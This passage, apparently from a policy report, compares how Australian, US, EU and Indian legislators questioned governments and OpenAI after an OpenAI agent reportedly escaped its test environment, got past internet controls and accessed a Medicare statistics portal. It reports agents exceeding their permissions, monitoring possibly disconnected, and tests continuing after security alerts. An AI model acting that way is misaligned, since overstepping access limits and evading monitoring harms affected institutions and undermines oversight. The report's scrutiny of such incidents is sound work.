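The portal held statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance system. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records. Albanese later called the direct consequences minor but said a similar incident elsewhere could be more serious.

### The hearing in Sydney

Three days after Albanese's announcement, the head of the inquiry said it had called the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic to appear, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026). An Australian committee has no practical way to force an executive to travel from California. OpenAI's Sam Altman declined and sent Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, whose lower profile meant less coverage, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*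 (2026).

Members pressed Kwon on the delay. He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before it contacted anyone, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. When a member asked why the company hadn't gone straight to ministers, he said staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* quotes him as conceding that "we should have done what you're suggesting".

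His first explanation might account for the four weeks between OpenAI recording the incident and reporting it, but it doesn't explain why the company sent the message to an inbox for the public. By 10 September, OpenAI already knew enough to describe the files its agent had read and the small test file the agent had created on the server.

Kwon promised that OpenAI would tell affected organisations immediately, even if it had only partial information. He said the company was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 and now monitored models in real time during training, with an alarm if one used the internet in a way it wasn't meant to. As some evidence that the new approach worked, he said OpenAI had alerted the state government of New South Wales to another hack the week before, within 48 hours. Members could check that claim with the state government, but they couldn't check the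 alarm because no Australian body had a right to inspect OpenAI's systems.

The hearing also revealed that OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which agents did things their users hadn't intended. The company was spending over US$500,000 a day using AI to search its records for more such incidents. Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. A government that relies on companies to report these incidents therefore can't tell from its own records how many it has missed.

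Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said his company had looked for similar cases and found none involving Australian government systems. He and Kwon said they would welcome a legal duty to report AI incidents, which the committee later made one of its main proposals.

The hearing covered much more than catastrophic risk. The committee's remit ranged from copyright to national security, and it heard from musicians and media organisations as well as AI developers. But unlike the MPs who heard Michael Cohen in 2023, who had only theory to discuss, members could ask about a real escape, and a company executive had to explain it in public.

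### What Australian officials had to disclose

Australian senators can question officials as well as ministers. Several times a year, Senate committees hold "estimates" hearings on departments' spending and activities, where officials answer questions with a minister present. An official who can't answer takes the question "on notice" and must reply in writing by a date the committee sets. Senators can also put written questions to ministers at any time. If a minister hasn't answered after 30 days, the senator can ask for an explanation in the chamber. The British House of Commons has no such step for ordinary written questions.

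The AI inquiry used a similar method. At an October hearing, Kate Chaney, an independent MP, asked about police action over the Medicare breach. The Australian Federal Police replied in writing in early November that it "has not received a formal report of crime and has not commenced a criminal ..." and saw no need for further action at that stage, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

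This answer is clearer than any of the eight British written answers on catastrophic risk. It states what had and hadn't happened, and anyone can quote it later. It also raises the question of why no government agency had made a formal report when the government was considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. When a journalist asked Albanese on 10 November whether the company had escaped charges because it had technically broken no law, he didn't answer directly.

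On 23 November Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for Services Australia, tabled almost 100 pages of correspondence after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. The correspondence showed that the government caused part of the delay. Staff took nearly 36 hours to notice the email, and news of the breach took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and the AI Safety Institute. The correspondence also showed that staffers worried OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready to.

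Under the law Australia is planning, a company could report an incident within hours, as required, but officials could still lose most of a week if the report went to the wrong place. The correspondence wasn't public when Kwon appeared, so the hearing dealt mainly with OpenAI's part in the delay.

Gallagher's release followed a request, and it isn't clear whether the Senate had formally ordered it. The Senate can order the release of documents, and does so far more readily than the British Commons because Australian governments have rarely had a Senate majority. Ministers can resist by claiming that disclosure would harm the public interest. Payman had already met such a refusal over Australia's ban on social media accounts for children. iTnews' *Gov faces Senate wrath over social media ban secrecy* reports that she expected to challenge the communications minister's claim and set a new deadline,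 and was prepared to have the minister's representative called to the Senate to explain the failure to comply. The Senate can embarrass a minister in this way and delay government bills, but it can't easily seize the documents.

### From the hearing to a promised regulator

On 12 October, six days after Kwon's evidence, the committee's Labor chair, Jo Briskey, and its Liberal deputy chair, Jonno Duniam, sent Albanese their early recommendations. On 10 November, Albanese announced mandatory duties for frontier developers and a regulator to enforce them. The committee's final report, *Artificial Intelligence – the Australian way*, followed within about three weeks and contained 46 recommendations.

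| Subject | Committee's letter, 12 October | Government's announcement, 10 November | Committee's final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent checks | Experts get access to company systems and must report the risks they find | Companies must allow independent evaluation | Evaluators work inside the company with "employee-like access" |
| Incidents | Prompt reports, with clear deadlines | "Rapid" reports, with no deadline given | Clear deadlines, and limits on using companies' reports to penalise them |
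| Training in Australia | The Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, sees new models early | Not among the announced duties | Australian agencies get early access |

UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies* reports the letter's contents and also mentions a proposal to monitor the risk of people using AI to develop biological weapons. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) sets out the government's duties. Companies would also have to maintain security controls throughout development, manage serious risks and publish their safety frameworks. The security requirement would apply to models before anyone outside the company uses them, so it departs from the British policy of regulating AI at the point of use.

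The limit on using companies' reports against them is one of the committee's more useful additions. A company that expects a fine for every incident it reports has a reason to look less hard for incidents. Under the committee's proposal, described in Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), regulators couldn't base a penalty on information the company had been obliged to hand over, but they could still investigate independently and impose penalties. A company might, however, report something early mainly to protect itself. The November announcement didn't address the question.

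Ministers accepted all 18 recommendations from a separate government review of the breach. One was to consider a "failure to prevent" offence for a company that develops a harmful model and doesn't take reasonable steps to stop the harm (Mayger, 2026, *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*). The offence would not require proof that anyone at the company intended the harm, which would be very difficult to establish if an agent chose its own way to complete a task. But because the recommendation was only to *consider* the offence, ministers could say they had carried it out without creating one. They published the recommendations but withheld the full review, apparently for reasons of national security.

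The announcement mixes firm and vague commitments. Members can check whether the government introduces a bill that creates a regulator, but not yet whether the law will cover a given company, because ministers haven't said which models count as frontier AI beyond calling them "the most sophisticated". They hadn't specified the penalties either, according to Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*. The timetable had already slipped a little. In October the government said it aimed to introduce legislation by the end of the year and pass it in early 2027, but by November it promised only further details by the end of the year and a bill in 2027.

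The committee does not deserve all the credit for the policy. Albanese promised national AI standards in July, before parliament had set up the committee and before he knew about the breach. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests*, ministers presented the standards as a way to protect the country's interests and secure jobs and investment. The breach gave the government a strong reason to extend its plans for safety, and the government's own review was examining many of the same problems as the committee. Still, the government said its measures were aligned with the committee's early advice, and the timing makes some influence plausible. The opposition's deputy chair had also signed the proposal the committee gave Albanese, which reduced the political risk of adopting it.

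The final report asks for a standing parliamentary committee on AI, and an earlier parliamentary report asked for something similar. The Parliament of Australia's *List of recommendations* calls for a permanent joint committee, set up by law, to provide "continuous" oversight. The present committee was temporary, created for a single inquiry. If nothing replaces it, other committees will have to check whether the regulator appears.

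### United States: letters to the company

The US Constitution bars members of Congress from holding executive office, so cabinet secretaries don't sit in either chamber or face a question time like Britain's. They testify before committees, which the majority party controls. In 2026 that was the Republicans. The easiest way for a minority member to seek answers about the Hugging Face attack was to write to OpenAI.

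On 31 July Andy Ogles, the Republican chair of a US House cyber security subcommittee, and Delia Ramirez, its senior Democrat, asked OpenAI's Sam Altman for a briefing. In their letter, published by the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), they said they were concerned that OpenAI had apparently failed to detect and stop its agents in real time. They set no deadline and listed no questions. Such briefings are often private, so even a thorough one might add nothing to the public record.

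Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, was more demanding. He and 28 colleagues sent Altman 23 questions on 10 August and asked for answers by 24 August. Their letter is unusually well designed (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). They first asked for a timeline in eight parts, including when the agent reached the internet and when OpenAI found out. They also asked how often models had escaped in earlier tests, who had classified the models' risk level and when, and what OpenAI still didn't know. The members wanted the company to publish its logs of the incident as well.

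OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week late. Two days later Casar called the response "insufficient" and gave the company until 15 September to improve it. He listed nine points on which he still wanted answers. The table lists six of them and relies on Casar's account of the reply, which OpenAI might dispute.

| What the members asked | What OpenAI provided, according to Casar |
|---|---|
| How many times had models reached the internet without permission? | A footnote about "earlier training and evaluation activities" in May and June, with no number |
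| Had monitoring systems been disconnected in earlier tests, as Reuters had reported? | Neither confirmation nor denial |
| How had OpenAI classified the models under its own safety framework? | No answer |
| What instructions and scoring did the agents receive? | Outside investigators described them, but nobody published them |
| Had OpenAI told the police or any government agency? | No agency named |
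| Would it stop pursuing AI that improves itself until it had adequate guardrails? | Nothing |

OpenAI had pointed Casar to its public presentation and to reports by outside investigators, including METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that study risks from advanced AI. In his second letter, Casar (2026) used these sources to say that OpenAI's security systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, and that the tests had continued both times. But he objected that the company had picked the investigators, given them six days of supervised access, and let them examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. The agents had first got past OpenAI's internet controls on 26 May, a month before that period began.

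Some of Casar's demands were unreasonable. No developer can honestly "guarantee" that an incident will never recur, and complete logs might show other hackers how to repeat the attack. Neither objection applies to the members' question about how many times in the past year an internal model had gone outside its authorised boundary, in training or testing, and how many of those cases OpenAI had disclosed to any government. A complete answer on 31 August would have included the Medicare breach, which OpenAI's security team had recorded nearly three weeks earlier. Australia received its email ten days after Casar received his reply.

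This is the strongest argument for questioning companies directly, because OpenAI had the information and no American cabinet member could have been expected to know it. It also shows how weak a letter is, since OpenAI could leave the number out and face only a second letter.

A congressional committee can do more by issuing a subpoena, a legal order to testify or produce documents. Unlike an Australian or British summons, it applies in the country where OpenAI's executives live. But individual members can't issue one, and a minority party usually can't either. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) reports that the Democrats won control of both chambers in November 2026 and gain subpoena power on 3 January 2027. Hendrix and Jackson's tracker of planned investigations suggests that catastrophic risk will compete with other subjects for committees'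 attention. Its entries for late November concern Google's dealings with schools, Nvidia chips in China and surveillance technology sold to the Department of Homeland Security. Ramirez, who signed both the July and August letters to Altman, wants to chair the homeland security committee's oversight subcommittee.

### The two American bills

On 23 September, Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders also introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development until federal rules were in place and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, a penalty that Global News compares to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Alex Sobel had introduced his bill in the Commons two weeks earlier. The US bill would have more effect than a British ban if it passed, because the leading developers are American, but the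 day before its introduction President Trump had told the UN that his country rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI". The sources for this report show no progress on the bill since its introduction.

The FRONTIER Act is less drastic and has a better chance of passing. It grew out of a 269-page draft that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. The draft covered so many subjects that up to eight House committees would have had to consider it, so Obernolte and Trahan split it up. Under the FRONTIER Act, companies training the most capable models would have to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and accept review by independent organisations. These duties closely resemble the Australian ones.

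The main political obstacle is a provision in the original draft that would override, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI models. Trahan's office said frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would become federal rules. A single national law would be simpler for developers, but states couldn't easily fix it if Congress made it too weak.

Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the bill was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee in mid-September, and he hoped for a hearing in November and a vote of the whole House on a combined package in December. He called the process "frustratingly slow". Sam Liccardo and 106 other House Democrats had just asked the Speaker to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so supporters of any bill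 that has not passed by 3 January will have to introduce it again.

### European Union: asking about a law that exists

Members of the European Parliament question the European Commission, which proposes EU laws and enforces some of them. The EU treaties oblige the Commission to reply. Each member can submit up to 20 written questions in any three-month period, and the Commission should answer within six weeks, or three if the member marks the question as a priority. The Commission can miss these deadlines, and its answers can be as bland as those from British departments.

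Unlike British MPs, members of the European Parliament can question the Commission about the AI Act, which the EU passed in 2024. The Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has such risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025. Under the Act as passed, the Commission could enforce them from August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

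While British members are still asking when the government will legislate, a member of the European Parliament can ask how many serious incident reports the Commission has received since August 2025, or whether it has evaluated a particular model. The Act also requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, so a member can ask where the list is. These questions have factual answers, and the Commission couldn't reply that it is keeping the matter under review without admitting that it hadn't done its job.

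Now that the AI Act is law, the Parliament can also use a stronger procedure. It can set up a committee of inquiry into alleged breaches of EU law or failures to apply it properly. Before the Act, no such inquiry could have examined systemic risk from AI models, because no EU law covered it.

But a binding law also gives the Commission new reasons not to answer. It has to protect companies' confidential information, and it can decline to discuss an open investigation. An incident may also fall outside the law, because the AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was an unreleased internal model, so a member could usefully ask whether the Act would cover a similar breach of a European ministry. The Parliament can't order the Commission to open a case. It can dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds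 vote, but it is very unlikely to do so over one unanswered question.

### India: keeping a list of promises

Each house of India's parliament has a Committee on Government Assurances, which tracks ministers' promises. The lower house set up its committee in 1953 and the upper house in 1972. Ministers can't serve on either committee.

Officials at the Ministry of Parliamentary Affairs search ministers' answers and speeches for statements that amount to an assurance, using a standard list of phrases that includes "the matter is under consideration" and "I shall look into it". The ministry sends each assurance to the department concerned, which has three months to fulfil it. When the department has done so, the government lays a report before the house. A department that needs longer must ask the committee for more time, and one that can't or won't fulfil an assurance must ask the committee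 to drop it. The committee can question officials about overdue assurances and publish its findings.

If an Indian minister said in the chamber that possible AI interventions were "under consideration", as Kanishka Narayan wrote to Byrne in September, officials would probably log that standard phrase as an assurance. Three months later, the department would have to report what it had considered and decided.

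Departments often ask for extensions, and some assurances stay on the list for years. A department can also satisfy the committee by reporting that it considered the matter and decided to do nothing, though this is still more than British members have usually received. The list includes only promises, so an Indian minister who only described existing work, as British ministers often do, would leave the committee with nothing to record. It isn't clear whether either committee has yet pursued an assurance about AI safety.

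### What each system can compel

In these systems, a deadline's force depends on the penalty for missing it. Rules set the Indian three-month and European six-week deadlines, but no rule or penalty enforced Casar's.

| Procedure | From whom | What it can compel | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia: committee inquiry | People and companies in Australia; foreign executives come by choice | Evidence and documents | A date the committee sets |
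| Australia: Senate written question | Ministers | An answer, or an explanation in the chamber for its absence | 30 days |
| Australia: Senate order for documents | Ministers, who may claim that disclosure would harm the public interest | Documents, or an explanation for withholding them | A date the Senate sets |
| EU: written question | The European Commission | A reply | Six weeks, or three for a priority question |
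| EU: committee of inquiry | Mainly EU bodies and member states | An investigation into how they have applied EU law, with limited power to force witnesses to attend | A date the Parliament sets |
| India: government assurance | The department whose minister made the promise | Fulfilment, or a request for more time or to drop it | Three months, often extended |
| United States: letter from a member | Any company or agency | Nothing | A date the member requests |
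| United States: committee subpoena | People and companies within American jurisdiction | Testimony and documents, with possible prosecution for refusal | A date in the subpoena |
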